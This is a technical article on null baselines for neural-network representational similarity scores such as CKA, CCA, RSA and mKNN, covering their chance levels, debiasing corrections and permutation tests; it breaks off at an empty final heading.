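# Null baselines for representational similarity and universality claims

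## Similarity scores, universality claims and null baselines

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks respond alike internally to the same inputs. To measure it, researchers feed the same inputs to both networks, record the activations (the numbers that the units of a chosen layer produce) and reduce the comparison to a single similarity score, which for most methods lies between 0 and 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys uses of these scores, which include studying how networks change during training, the effects of width and depth, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

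High scores also serve as evidence for universality, the broader claim that separately trained models learn the same representations or the same individual features. But two networks with nothing relevant in common can also score high. A null baseline is the score that the same procedure gives when the claimed relation is absent by construction, and only the difference between the real score and that baseline supports the claim.

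### A layer as a table

A layer's representation of a set of inputs is the table of its activations on those inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. The table has n rows and d columns, where n is the sample size and d is the width of the layer.

Two networks that receive the same inputs produce tables whose rows correspond, so row 5 belongs to the same picture or sentence in both, but the columns do not. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves the function the network computes unchanged, so the order of the units is an arbitrary result of the random starting weights. Unit 17 in one network is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 in another than to resemble unit 300. The index of an attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from one word position to another, is also arbitrary within its layer, as Trott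 points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, although the position of the layer itself is not.

Reordering the columns solves only part of the problem, because one network may use several units to do what another does with one. Li, Yosinski and colleagues already allowed for this in *Convergent Learning* (2015), which examined whether different networks learn the same representations. They counted two networks as convergent if individual features were similar or if groups of features spanned similar low-dimensional spaces. They tried three ways of aligning networks: pairing units one to one, predicting one unit from a few others, and matching groups of units with each other.

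A usable score must therefore stay the same under some changes to the table, a property called invariance. Three kinds of change form a rough hierarchy, each including the one before it. The mildest is reordering the columns. The second is rotating or reflecting the rows, regarded as points in d-dimensional space, which preserves all distances between inputs. The third is applying an invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others as long as no information is lost. Separately, one can multiply the whole table by a constant (uniform scaling) or add the same row to every row (a shift). Which of these should count as "no difference" depends on the question. For example, Klabunde and colleagues note that when the axes of word embeddings have meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", a rotation loses those meanings.

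### From CCA to CKA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for comparing two sets of variables. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of each table such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, with correlation ρ₁. It then finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, and continues until there are as many correlations as columns in the narrower table. The usual score is the mean of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either table doesn't change the score, because the weights can adjust to compensate.

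Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) brought this method to deep networks in *SVCCA*. They treated each unit as a vector of its n responses and a layer as the space those vectors span. Their procedure first keeps only the highest-variance directions in each layer, typically enough to account for 99% of the variance, because they considered the rest mostly noise. It then applies CCA to the directions that remain. To support the first step, they showed that 25 directions chosen with SVCCA kept nearly the full accuracy of an image classifier's 512-unit layer.

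To demonstrate the method, they trained two small networks from different random starting weights to predict the same four simple functions of a single number. The most active units of the two networks traced quite different curves over the dataset, while the leading SVCCA directions coincided almost exactly, up to sign. The match is striking, but SVCCA searches for directions that match, and such a search will find some agreement between almost any two tables. The demonstration doesn't show how much agreement to expect from the search alone.

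Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected to making similarity scores invariant to invertible linear maps. The case for this invariance is that the next layer can undo any such map by adjusting its weights, so the map doesn't change what the network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues replied first with a short theorem. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its table has full rank, every score with this invariance gives it the same value as any other such layer, because an invertible linear map can turn any such table into any other. Some convolutional networks have layers with more units than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues also argued that training depends on the scale of different directions. Networks trained from different starting weights develop similar directions of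 large variance, and a score that ignores scale can't distinguish networks that share only those directions from networks that share only directions of tiny variance.

They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which is invariant to rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and shifts, and to nothing looser. Write X and Y for the two tables after subtracting from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

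$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The numerator adds up the squared products between every column of X and every column of Y. By an algebraic identity it also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's dot product in X times its dot product in Y. CKA is therefore high when the pairs of inputs that lie in similar directions in one network do so in the other as well. The formula was not new to statistics, where it had the name RV coefficient. A version of CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of closeness, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this changed little in most of their experiments.

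### Linear CKA by hand

Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of two units, and the inputs are four pictures. The columns below already have mean zero.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| car | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| truck | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The numerator is calculated from the products between the units of the two networks. Unit 1 of A times unit 1 of B, summed over the inputs, gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The other three pairs give 0, so the numerator, which is the sum of the squares, is 64.

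Within A, the sum is 16 for unit 1 with itself, 2 for unit 2 with itself, and 0 for the two units with each other, so the first factor of the denominator is √(16² + 2²) ≈ 16.1. Within B, the corresponding sums are 4, 2 and 0, so the second factor is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47. The result is 64 / (16.1 × 4.47) ≈ 0.89.

Networks A and B both separate animals from vehicles but share nothing else. A gives cat and dog different rows and car and truck identical ones, and B does the reverse. Their CKA is still near 0.9 because the shared contrast accounts for 16/18 of the variance in A and 4/6 of it in B. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance it explains. Plain CCA, which lacks this weighting, finds one perfectly matched direction (animal against vehicle) and one with no counterpart, so its correlations are 1 and 0 and their mean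 is 0.5.

The theorem about wide layers applies here too. If each network had a third unit, with almost any values, the mean CCA correlation would be exactly 1, because four inputs allow only three independent directions after centring and both networks would span all of them.

### Distances, rotations and neighbours

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008 to compare sets of measurements whose individual channels do not match up, such as recordings from two brains. RSA computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each set, then correlates the two lists of distances. The usual Spearman correlation depends only on the ranking of the distances, so their absolute values have no effect, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) states.

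Whether rotations leave RSA unchanged depends on the distance it uses. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes RSA as invariant to rotations, but according to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the original version is not. Rotations preserve Euclidean distances. The original version instead used one minus the correlation between two rows, which a rotation can change because computing the correlation involves subtracting each row's average over the units.

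The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart two tables remain after one rotates or reflects one of them to fit the other as closely as possible. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use its square:

$$d(X,Y)=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

Here ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values of a matrix. If one first centres both tables and scales them to unit size, the distance lies between 0 (a perfect fit) and 2, and low values mean similar representations.

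The mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses less information than any of these. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k other inputs closest to it in the first table and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

which is the average share of neighbours that the two tables have in common. Any change that leaves each input's set of k neighbours intact leaves mKNN intact, however much it distorts the distances themselves.

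The following table gives each score for the four pictures above. Nothing changes between its rows except the method of comparison.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same | Value for networks A and B |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | any invertible linear map, shifts | 0.50 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.89 |
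| RSA (Euclidean distance, Spearman) | anything that keeps the ranking of distances | 0.92 |
| Procrustes (squared, centred and scaled tables) | rotation, reflection; scaling and shifts through the preparation | 0.46, where 0 is a perfect fit |
| mKNN with k = 1 | anything that keeps each input's nearest neighbour | 1.00 |

So mKNN gives perfect agreement, since the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog and the car's is the truck in both networks, while CCA gives half agreement. Neither score is wrong, and such disagreements also occur in real networks. Ding and colleagues point out that common scores disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues said that they do, whereas earlier work, including that of Raghu and colleagues, had suggested little similarity in the intermediate layers.

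### Grades of universality claim

"The models learned the same thing" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The claim that two models have similar representations can mean that their overall geometry matches, so inputs that are far apart in one model are far apart in the other, in roughly the same proportions. CKA, RSA and the Procrustes distance measure this. A weaker claim is that only the neighbourhoods match, so each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, whatever the distances. mKNN measures this. The best-known recent claim of convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models come to represent the world alike as they grow, even across images and text. Huh et al. used both kinds of score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) observes that if the full geometry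 matches, the neighbourhoods match too, but the converse does not hold.

The implication is guaranteed only for an exact match. If we replaced the four pictures with a hundred pictures of animals and a hundred of vehicles, both networks might separate the two groups widely but arrange the members of each group independently. CKA could still be high, even though most of an animal's ten nearest neighbours would differ between the networks.

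A stronger claim concerns individual features, which are properties of the input, such as a curve or a dog's head, that a unit or combination of units responds to. *Zoom In*, an essay on reverse-engineering image networks, contains the classic statement: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." No score that is invariant to rotation can establish this. For example, CKA equals 1 when one table is a rotated copy of the other, even if no unit in the first network behaves like any unit in the second. Supporting the claim requires matching individual features across networks.

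The word "circuits" in that sentence extends the claim to the computation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, so two models could have the same features but combine them differently. They could also give the same answers through different computations. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish functional similarity, which compares outputs, from representational similarity because similar outputs do not guarantee similar representations. If two models' outputs differ, however, their representations must generally differ at some layer.

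Direct evidence on whether models share computations is recent and mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compared transformer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, which behaved alike on the task. The Qwen models shared a consistent circuit in which a few localised attention heads supplied the information that the task required, but in other families that information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, typically a few hundred features shared by a pair of vision models were enough to reproduce 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. These results need not conflict, because one concerns language models and the other image classifiers, and the methods also differ.

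Whether features and circuits recur across models matters for interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained network, because the work is slow and researchers do it one model at a time. If they recur, an explanation found in one model is a reasonable first guess about the next; otherwise, researchers have to study each model from the beginning.

### What a null baseline is

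Gröger and colleagues write that a similarity score is "uninterpretable without a baseline". The simplest baseline for the claim that two representations are related at all is the score after shuffling the rows of one table, so that the cat's row in A is paired with, say, the truck's row in B. Shuffling removes the correspondence between the two tables but leaves the set of rows in each unchanged.

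Four inputs have only 24 orderings, including the original, so CKA can be computed for all of them. It is 0.29 in 16 orderings, 0.89 (the same as the real score) in 4, and 0.94 in the other 4, with an average of 0.50. A third of all possible pairings therefore score at least 0.89, which makes the real score weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Four inputs are far too few for a real comparison, but baselines can be high with larger samples too, because the chance level of CKA rises with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. A few hundred inputs may be too few for a layer with thousands of units.

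That third is a p-value, the share of null scores that are at least as high as the real one. It measures how surprising the score would be if the null were true, whereas effect size measures how far the score rises above the null. A very small p-value can accompany a negligible effect. Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.05 on many thousands of inputs, and a thousand shuffles never give more than 0.04. The p-value is about 0.001, but the similarity is still negligible. With enough inputs, the shuffled scores cluster so tightly that almost any real relation, however slight, becomes significant. A p-value also depends only on rank, so squaring every score would change the gap between score and baseline but not the p-value. Gröger and colleagues therefore report a p-value beside a calibrated score, which is 0 at the upper edge of the shuffled scores and 1 for identical representations.

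A score that exceeds one null baseline also may not support the claim being made, because different claims need different baselines. Shuffling the rows tests whether two networks are related at all, and networks that process the same photographs nearly always are, even without training. To show that training makes networks alike, a study needs to compare them with untrained networks. If the claim is that larger models are more alike, the baseline must include whatever increase in the score model size would produce by chance.

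A similarity score also needs an upper reference point. Ding and colleagues counted a difference as detectable only if it exceeded the distance between networks trained from different random seeds. The similarity between such networks indicates the highest score one can reasonably expect. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between them approaches 1 as the layers get wider. A CKA of 0.9 between two wide networks may therefore be lower than one would get by training the same network twice. Between two narrower networks, it may be the highest score one could expect, and with only a handful of inputs it may be no higher than chance. A score of 0.9 also means something different under mKNN than under CKA.

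When a high score does not reflect the claimed relation, the usual explanations are these:

- Chance: with wide layers and few inputs, unrelated tables score well above zero on most measures.
- Shared input structure: two pictures that are nearly identical as pixels will lie close together in almost any network, including one that has learned nothing.
- Outliers: a few inputs with very large activations can determine most of a score that weights directions by variance.
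- Choice of dataset: the same two networks may look alike on one collection of inputs and unlike on another.
- Search over many pairs: the best match among thousands of layer pairs or feature pairs will be high even if every pair is unrelated.

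## The chance level of each score in theory

The chance level of a score is its average for two unrelated tables. It depends on the number of inputs n and the table widths d₁ and d₂, and for most scores one can work it out on paper. The unrelated tables can be independent random numbers from a normal distribution, or real activations with the rows of one table shuffled. The two versions mostly agree, and shuffling needs no assumption about the data.

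### CCA: perfect correlations from noise

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem implies that CCA gives a perfect score to any two layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, so it can't distinguish between them.

After centring, each column is a list of n numbers that sum to zero, so it lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Let Q_X and Q_Y be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same spaces as the columns of X and Y. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Suppose that X has at least n − 1 units and full rank. Its columns span the whole space, so Q_XQ_Xᵀ leaves every centred vector as it was, and

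$$(Q_X^{\top}Q_Y)^{\top}(Q_X^{\top}Q_Y)=Q_Y^{\top}Q_XQ_X^{\top}Q_Y=Q_Y^{\top}Q_Y=I$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squared correlations, so every correlation is 1. This holds for any Y, so only one of the two layers needs to be wide. The same thing happens in a regression with as many predictors as data points, which fits any outcome exactly.

Perfect correlations appear well before that point. Two subspaces with d₁ and d₂ dimensions inside a space of n − 1 dimensions must share at least d₁ + d₂ − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a correlation of exactly 1. Two 768-unit layers of pure noise, compared on 1,024 inputs, have 513 perfect correlations. In the earlier example, the four pictures give a three-dimensional space, where two planes always share a line. Any two layers with two independent units each would therefore have had a perfectly matched direction, as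 networks A and B did.

When the widths are smaller than this, the average is still not zero. The sum of the squared correlations equals the trace of P_XP_Y, where P_X = Q_XQ_Xᵀ is the projection onto the space that X spans. Now shuffle the rows of X in every possible way and average the resulting projections. In the averaged matrix all diagonal entries are equal, all off-diagonal entries are equal, and every row still sums to zero. Only a multiple of the centring matrix H (which subtracts the mean from a column) has that form, and since the trace of P_X is d₁, the multiple is d₁/(n − 1). The average sum of squared correlations is therefore d₁d₂/(n − 1). Dividing by the number of correlations, which is the smaller width, gives

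$$\text{mean of }\rho^2=\frac{\max(d_1,d_2)}{n-1}$$

or roughly d/n for equal widths. This holds for any data after shuffling, as long as the columns are linearly independent.

The largest correlation is much higher than the average. For large tables of noise, random matrix theory (the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices) gives the whole distribution of squared correlations, which statisticians call the Wachter distribution after Kenneth Wachter. With a = d₁/n and b = d₂/n, and a + b below 1, its upper edge corresponds to a correlation of

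$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{b(1-a)}$$

If both networks have d = 256 and n = 1,024, then a = b = 0.25. The mean squared correlation is 0.25, and the mean unsquared correlation, which is the usual CCA score, is about 0.44. The largest correlation is about √0.75 ≈ 0.87, even though the networks are unrelated and there are four times as many inputs as units. The formula for the largest correlation reaches 1 when a + b = 1, beyond which the two subspaces must overlap.

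In their simulations with independent noise, Gröger and colleagues report that mean CCA peaks when d is near n and then falls in proportion to n/d. This fall is consistent with the proof, because it comes from dividing the sum of the n − 1 perfect correlations by d instead of by n − 1. They also found that SVCCA barely depends on width, because it first reduces each layer to a fixed small number of directions. If it keeps k directions in each layer, the mean squared correlation under shuffling is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.02 for 25 directions and 1,024 inputs. If it instead kept enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, it would keep nearly every direction of a noisy layer, and the chance level would rise with width again.

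### Linear CKA: many small coincidences

Linear CKA has no such ceiling at d = n, but its chance level also rises with width. The sample covariance of two unrelated units is close to zero but almost never exactly zero. The numerator sums the squares of these covariances, so positive and negative values cannot cancel.

Gröger and colleagues prove that for two independent tables, each with uncorrelated units of variance 1, the squared covariances between the two tables' units sum on average to d₁d₂/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ covariances, and the square of each averages 1/(n − 1). When both widths and the sample size are 1,024, a typical covariance is only about 0.03, but there are more than a million of them, and their squares sum to about 1,025.

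Turning this into a chance level for CKA also requires the denominator. For simplicity, we ignore centring and assume all entries are independent standard normal.

1. Each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, with an average square of n. There are d₁d₂ entries, so the numerator averages nd₁d₂.
2. Each of the d₁ diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, and its own average square is n(n + 2).
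3. Each of the d₁(d₁ − 1) off-diagonal entries of XᵀX has an average square of n.
4. The last two steps add up to nd₁(d₁ + n + 1), and the same holds for Y with d₂.

Dividing the numerator by the square roots of the two denominator terms gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_1d_2}{(d_1+n+1)(d_2+n+1)}}$$

Smilde and colleagues published this approximation for linear CKA under its older statistical name, the RV coefficient. It is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio. When both representations have d units and there are n inputs, it reduces to d/(d + n + 1), which is close to d/n when inputs far outnumber units and approaches 1 when units far outnumber inputs.

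For two layers of d = 1,024 units compared on n = 1,024 inputs, the chance level of CKA is 0.50. Widening both layers to 4,096 units raises it to 0.80, and two layers of 768 units compared on 10,000 inputs have a chance level of 0.07. If a study compared small and large models on the same 1,024 inputs, CKA would therefore rise with model size even if the activations were noise.

The limit of 1 also has a geometric explanation. When a table of noise is much wider than it is long, its rows have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each input is about equally far from every other. All such tables have nearly the same shape, and because CKA compares shapes, it gives any two of them a score near 1. The Procrustes distance between them also falls towards 0, a perfect fit, because a rotation can carry one set of equal, perpendicular rows onto another. RSA doesn't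 have this problem because it compares only the rankings of the distances. After shuffling, each pair of inputs in one table is equally likely to line up with any pair in the other, so the average RSA score is zero. In the simulations of Gröger and colleagues, it stayed near zero at every width.

The inflation doesn't go away when the networks really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two networks in which each unit shares a fraction r of its variance with its counterpart in the other network, so the true CKA, measured on unlimited inputs, is r². They prove that with a fixed number of inputs the measured score tends to 1 as the layers widen, whatever r is. Averaging the numerator and denominator as above gives the size of the effect at a finite width:

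$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}}\approx c+(1-c)\,r^2,\qquad c=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, the chance level c is 0.80, so the measured CKA ranges from 0.80 for unrelated representations to 1 for identical ones. A true CKA of 0.25 gives a measured CKA of 0.85, and a true CKA of 0.50 gives 0.90.

### Effective dimensions

In real activations, a few directions usually carry much of the variance, which makes the chance level of CKA considerably lower than it would be for noise of equal strength in every direction.

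The usual measure of how many directions matter is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the layer's principal directions, then

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This equals d when all d directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. The averaging argument used for CCA applies to CKA too, with XXᵀ in place of the projection. It shows that the average CKA over all shuffles is exactly

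$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

where the participation ratios come from the n inputs themselves. In the example with four pictures, γ is 1.25 for network A and 1.8 for network B, so the formula gives 1.50/3 = 0.50. That matches the average over all 24 orderings.

Sampling noise spreads a little of a layer's variance into other directions, and the chance level for two layers with true participation ratio γ is approximately γ/(γ + n), the earlier formula with the effective dimension in place of the width. On 1,024 inputs, a 4,096-unit layer whose variance lies in 30 equally strong directions has a chance level of about 0.03, whereas 4,096 equally noisy units have a chance level of 0.80. Width alone is therefore a poor guide to how inflated a published CKA score is. The formula that uses the width d is close to a worst case, and anyone who has the activations can compute the chance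 level from the participation ratios.

None of this helps CCA, which ignores how much variance each direction has, so its chance level stays at d/(n − 1).

### A simulation with random matrices

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix drawn from a standard normal distribution with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA, which they call biased CKA, rose steeply with the width of the second matrix, while two corrected versions stayed at about zero throughout.

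For this set-up, the approximation predicts the following curve:

| Width of the second matrix | Predicted chance level of ordinary CKA |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 250,000 | 0.71 |

The curve flattens at about 0.71 because the matrix of fixed width contributes a factor of √(1,024/2,049) ≈ 0.71, however wide the other becomes. Murphy and colleagues write in their abstract that independent random data can drive biased CKA to its maximum value. According to the formula, this happens only if both matrices widen. To reach 0.99 with 1,024 inputs, each would need about 100,000 columns.

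They ran the simulation to inform comparisons of networks with brain recordings, where inputs are scarce because each one takes scanner time. Their brain-imaging data covered 720 images, and the regions they compared ranged from an average of 112 measurement points in one face-selective area (the left FFA) to 997 in the primary visual cortex. If the recordings were pure noise, the formula implies that the primary visual cortex would score about twice as high as the left FFA against any given network layer, only because it has more measurement points. Real recordings have fewer effective dimensions than noise, so the gap would be smaller, but the inflation persisted when they shuffled real recordings.

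### Removing the diagonal

The inflation in CKA comes from the diagonal terms of its numerator, so it can be removed. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the tables of dot products between inputs. The numerator is the sum of K_ij L_ij over all pairs i and j, including those where i = j. The diagonal entries K_ii and L_ii are the squared lengths of row i in X and Y, so they are positive for every input, and their product adds to the score even if the two networks' representations are unrelated. For independent noise, before centring, the products with i ≠ j average to zero, so the diagonal accounts for the whole expected numerator.

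The modified RV coefficient (RV2), also from Smilde and colleagues, sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and otherwise follows the formula for CKA:

$$\mathrm{RV2}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019), in *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, applied RV2 to deep networks as a substitute for CKA that depends less on dataset size. Their networks recognised English or Dutch speech sounds. One started with the weights of a Dutch network and then trained on English, with its early layers frozen at first. RV2 correctly placed those layers closer to the Dutch network than to the English one, so the correction did not remove the expected similarity.

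RV2 leaves a small positive bias. Centring makes every row of K sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries must offset the positive diagonal and are slightly negative on average in both tables, and the product of two negative averages is positive. With hundreds of inputs the effect is negligible, around 0.001 for noise with d = n = 1,024, but for the four pictures the average RV2 over all orderings is still 0.21.

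Debiased CKA removes this bias too. CKA is a normalised version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, and the ordinary formula estimates HSIC with an upward bias. Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator by averaging only over combinations in which no input occurs twice. In an updated version of their paper, Kornblith and colleagues put this estimator into CKA. The computation starts from K with its diagonal set to zero, which we can call A, and replaces each off-diagonal entry by

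$$\tilde A_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}A_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}A_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}$$

while the diagonal stays at zero. The same steps turn L into a matrix B̃. Debiased CKA is the sum of Ã_ij B̃_ij divided by the square roots of the sums of Ã_ij² and B̃_ij². Both matrices now have a zero diagonal and rows that sum to zero. Averaged over all shuffles, such a matrix vanishes entirely, so the average debiased CKA under shuffling is exactly zero for any data. The method also works with measures of closeness other than the dot product, whereas RV2 covers only the linear case.

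An unbiased score can still vary widely by chance, as the four pictures show. Of their 24 orderings, 8 give a debiased CKA of 1 and the other 16 give −0.5, so the average is 0, as it should be. The real ordering is one of the 8, but a third of all orderings score as high, so its perfect score is no stronger evidence of similarity than the 0.89 from ordinary CKA. Debiasing moves the centre of the chance distribution to zero, but accounting for its spread requires a separate test.

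### When the units are a sample too

The corrections so far all concern the number of inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the units are often a sample too. An electrode array records several hundred neurons out of many millions, which causes an error in the opposite direction.

The denominator of CKA compares each table with itself, so the same units occur on both sides of the product and their chance fluctuations add up, just as repeated inputs do on the diagonal. The numerator compares different units and has no such term. Since only the denominator is too large, the score comes out too small. If an experiment records q₁ and q₂ units from populations with participation ratios γ₁ and γ₂, then approximately

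$$\text{debiased CKA}\approx\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{q_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{q_2}\right)}}$$

Chun and colleagues tested this on simulated populations that had a true CKA of 1 and activity with 300 effective dimensions. With 200 units recorded from each population, the formula gives 0.40, and their simulations agreed.

They derived an estimator that also leaves out terms in which a unit occurs twice, and tested it on recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They first split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into two groups. Both groups sample the same population, so the true CKA should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both far below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, it gave a CKA of about 0.6 for V1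 (an early visual area), 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT (a late visual area).

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stayed at zero in the random-matrix simulation, and took this as evidence that it doesn't depend on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this follows only when the true CKA is 0, because the error multiplies the true value. For related representations, debiased CKA still changes with the number of units.

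Whether the second correction applies to an artificial network depends on what the units are supposed to represent. Someone who records every unit of a layer has the whole population, so there is nothing to extrapolate to. If they keep only a random subset of the units to save memory, the correction matters. Gröger and colleagues tested the new estimator on synthetic tables. When the tables shared a signal, it stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. When the tables were independent, it fluctuated widely around zero. They attributed this behavior to their set-up, in which the columns were independent by construction. The behavior is a reason not to use the estimator as a general replacement for debiased CKA.

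### Neighbour overlap

For mKNN the chance level takes only a few lines. Fix one input. In the first table it has k nearest neighbours out of n − 1 candidates. If the second table is unrelated, its k neighbours there are a random draw from the same n − 1 candidates. Each of the k has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being in the first set, so on average k²/(n − 1) neighbours coincide, and dividing by k gives

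$$\mathrm{mKNN}_{\text{chance}}=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues prove the formula for independent tables without ties in the distances, and after shuffling it holds for any data. In the four-picture example with k = 1, the formula gives 1/3, which is the average over all 24 orderings, since 8 score 1 and the rest score 0.

The chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on layer width because the score uses only the identity of the neighbours. Adding units changes the distances, and in a wide layer of noise they all become nearly equal, but each input still has exactly k nearest neighbours among the same n − 1 candidates. The chance level therefore depends only on k and n, which the researcher chooses.

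The table below compares the chance levels for two layers of noise with equal width.

| Score | d = 256, n = 1,024 | d = 1,024, n = 1,024 | d = 4,096, n = 1,024 | d = 768, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Linear CKA | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mKNN with k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

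An mKNN of 0.10 with k = 10 on 1,024 inputs is ten times its chance level, while a linear CKA of 0.50 may be no higher than chance. With k = 100, the chance level of mKNN is also about 0.10. If the inputs contributed independently, the standard deviation of mKNN at chance would be only about 0.001 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. Gröger and colleagues note that this independence is an extra assumption, because all the inputs share the same pool of neighbours. These chance levels apply to a single pair of layers, not to the highest score among many pairs.

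## The permutation test on shuffled input pairings

A chance-level formula gives the average score of two unrelated layers. Judging a real score also requires knowing how widely chance scores spread around that average, and for many similarity scores nobody has derived a formula for the spread. A permutation test estimates both the average and the spread from the activations, and it works for any similarity score.

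### From shuffles to a p-value

Let X and Y be the tables of two layers on the same n inputs. The test has five steps:

1. Compute the score of X and Y with the correct pairing of rows.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order and leave X alone.
3. Compute the same score for X and the reordered Y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

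$$p=\frac{1+b}{K+1}$$

For a distance such as Procrustes, where low values mean similar, one counts the shuffled distances that are at least as low.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real pairing, which is one of the possible orderings. If the two layers are unrelated, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores, so p is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. Without the 1, p would be 0 if all 200 shuffles scored lower than the real pairing, and no finite number of shuffles can justify that value.

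The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(K + 1), or about 0.005 for 200 shuffles. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports p = 1/100,001 for a gain in accuracy that none of its 100,000 random draws matched. This floor matters in studies with many comparisons. The simplest way to keep the risk of any false positive below 5% across 204 comparisons is to require p ≤ 0.05/204 for each, which takes at least 4,079 shuffles, however similar the layers are. Gröger and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If all 204 comparisons reach p = 0.005, they all pass this correction.

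Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. Over 50 random seeds, their estimates of the upper edge of the chance scores settled by about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores of unrelated data settled near zero by 100 to 200. Shuffling takes little compute for CKA, RSA and mKNN, because each shuffle only rearranges a table of dot products, distances or neighbours that is computed once. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for mKNN. By contrast, CCA and Procrustes need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

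### The calibrated score

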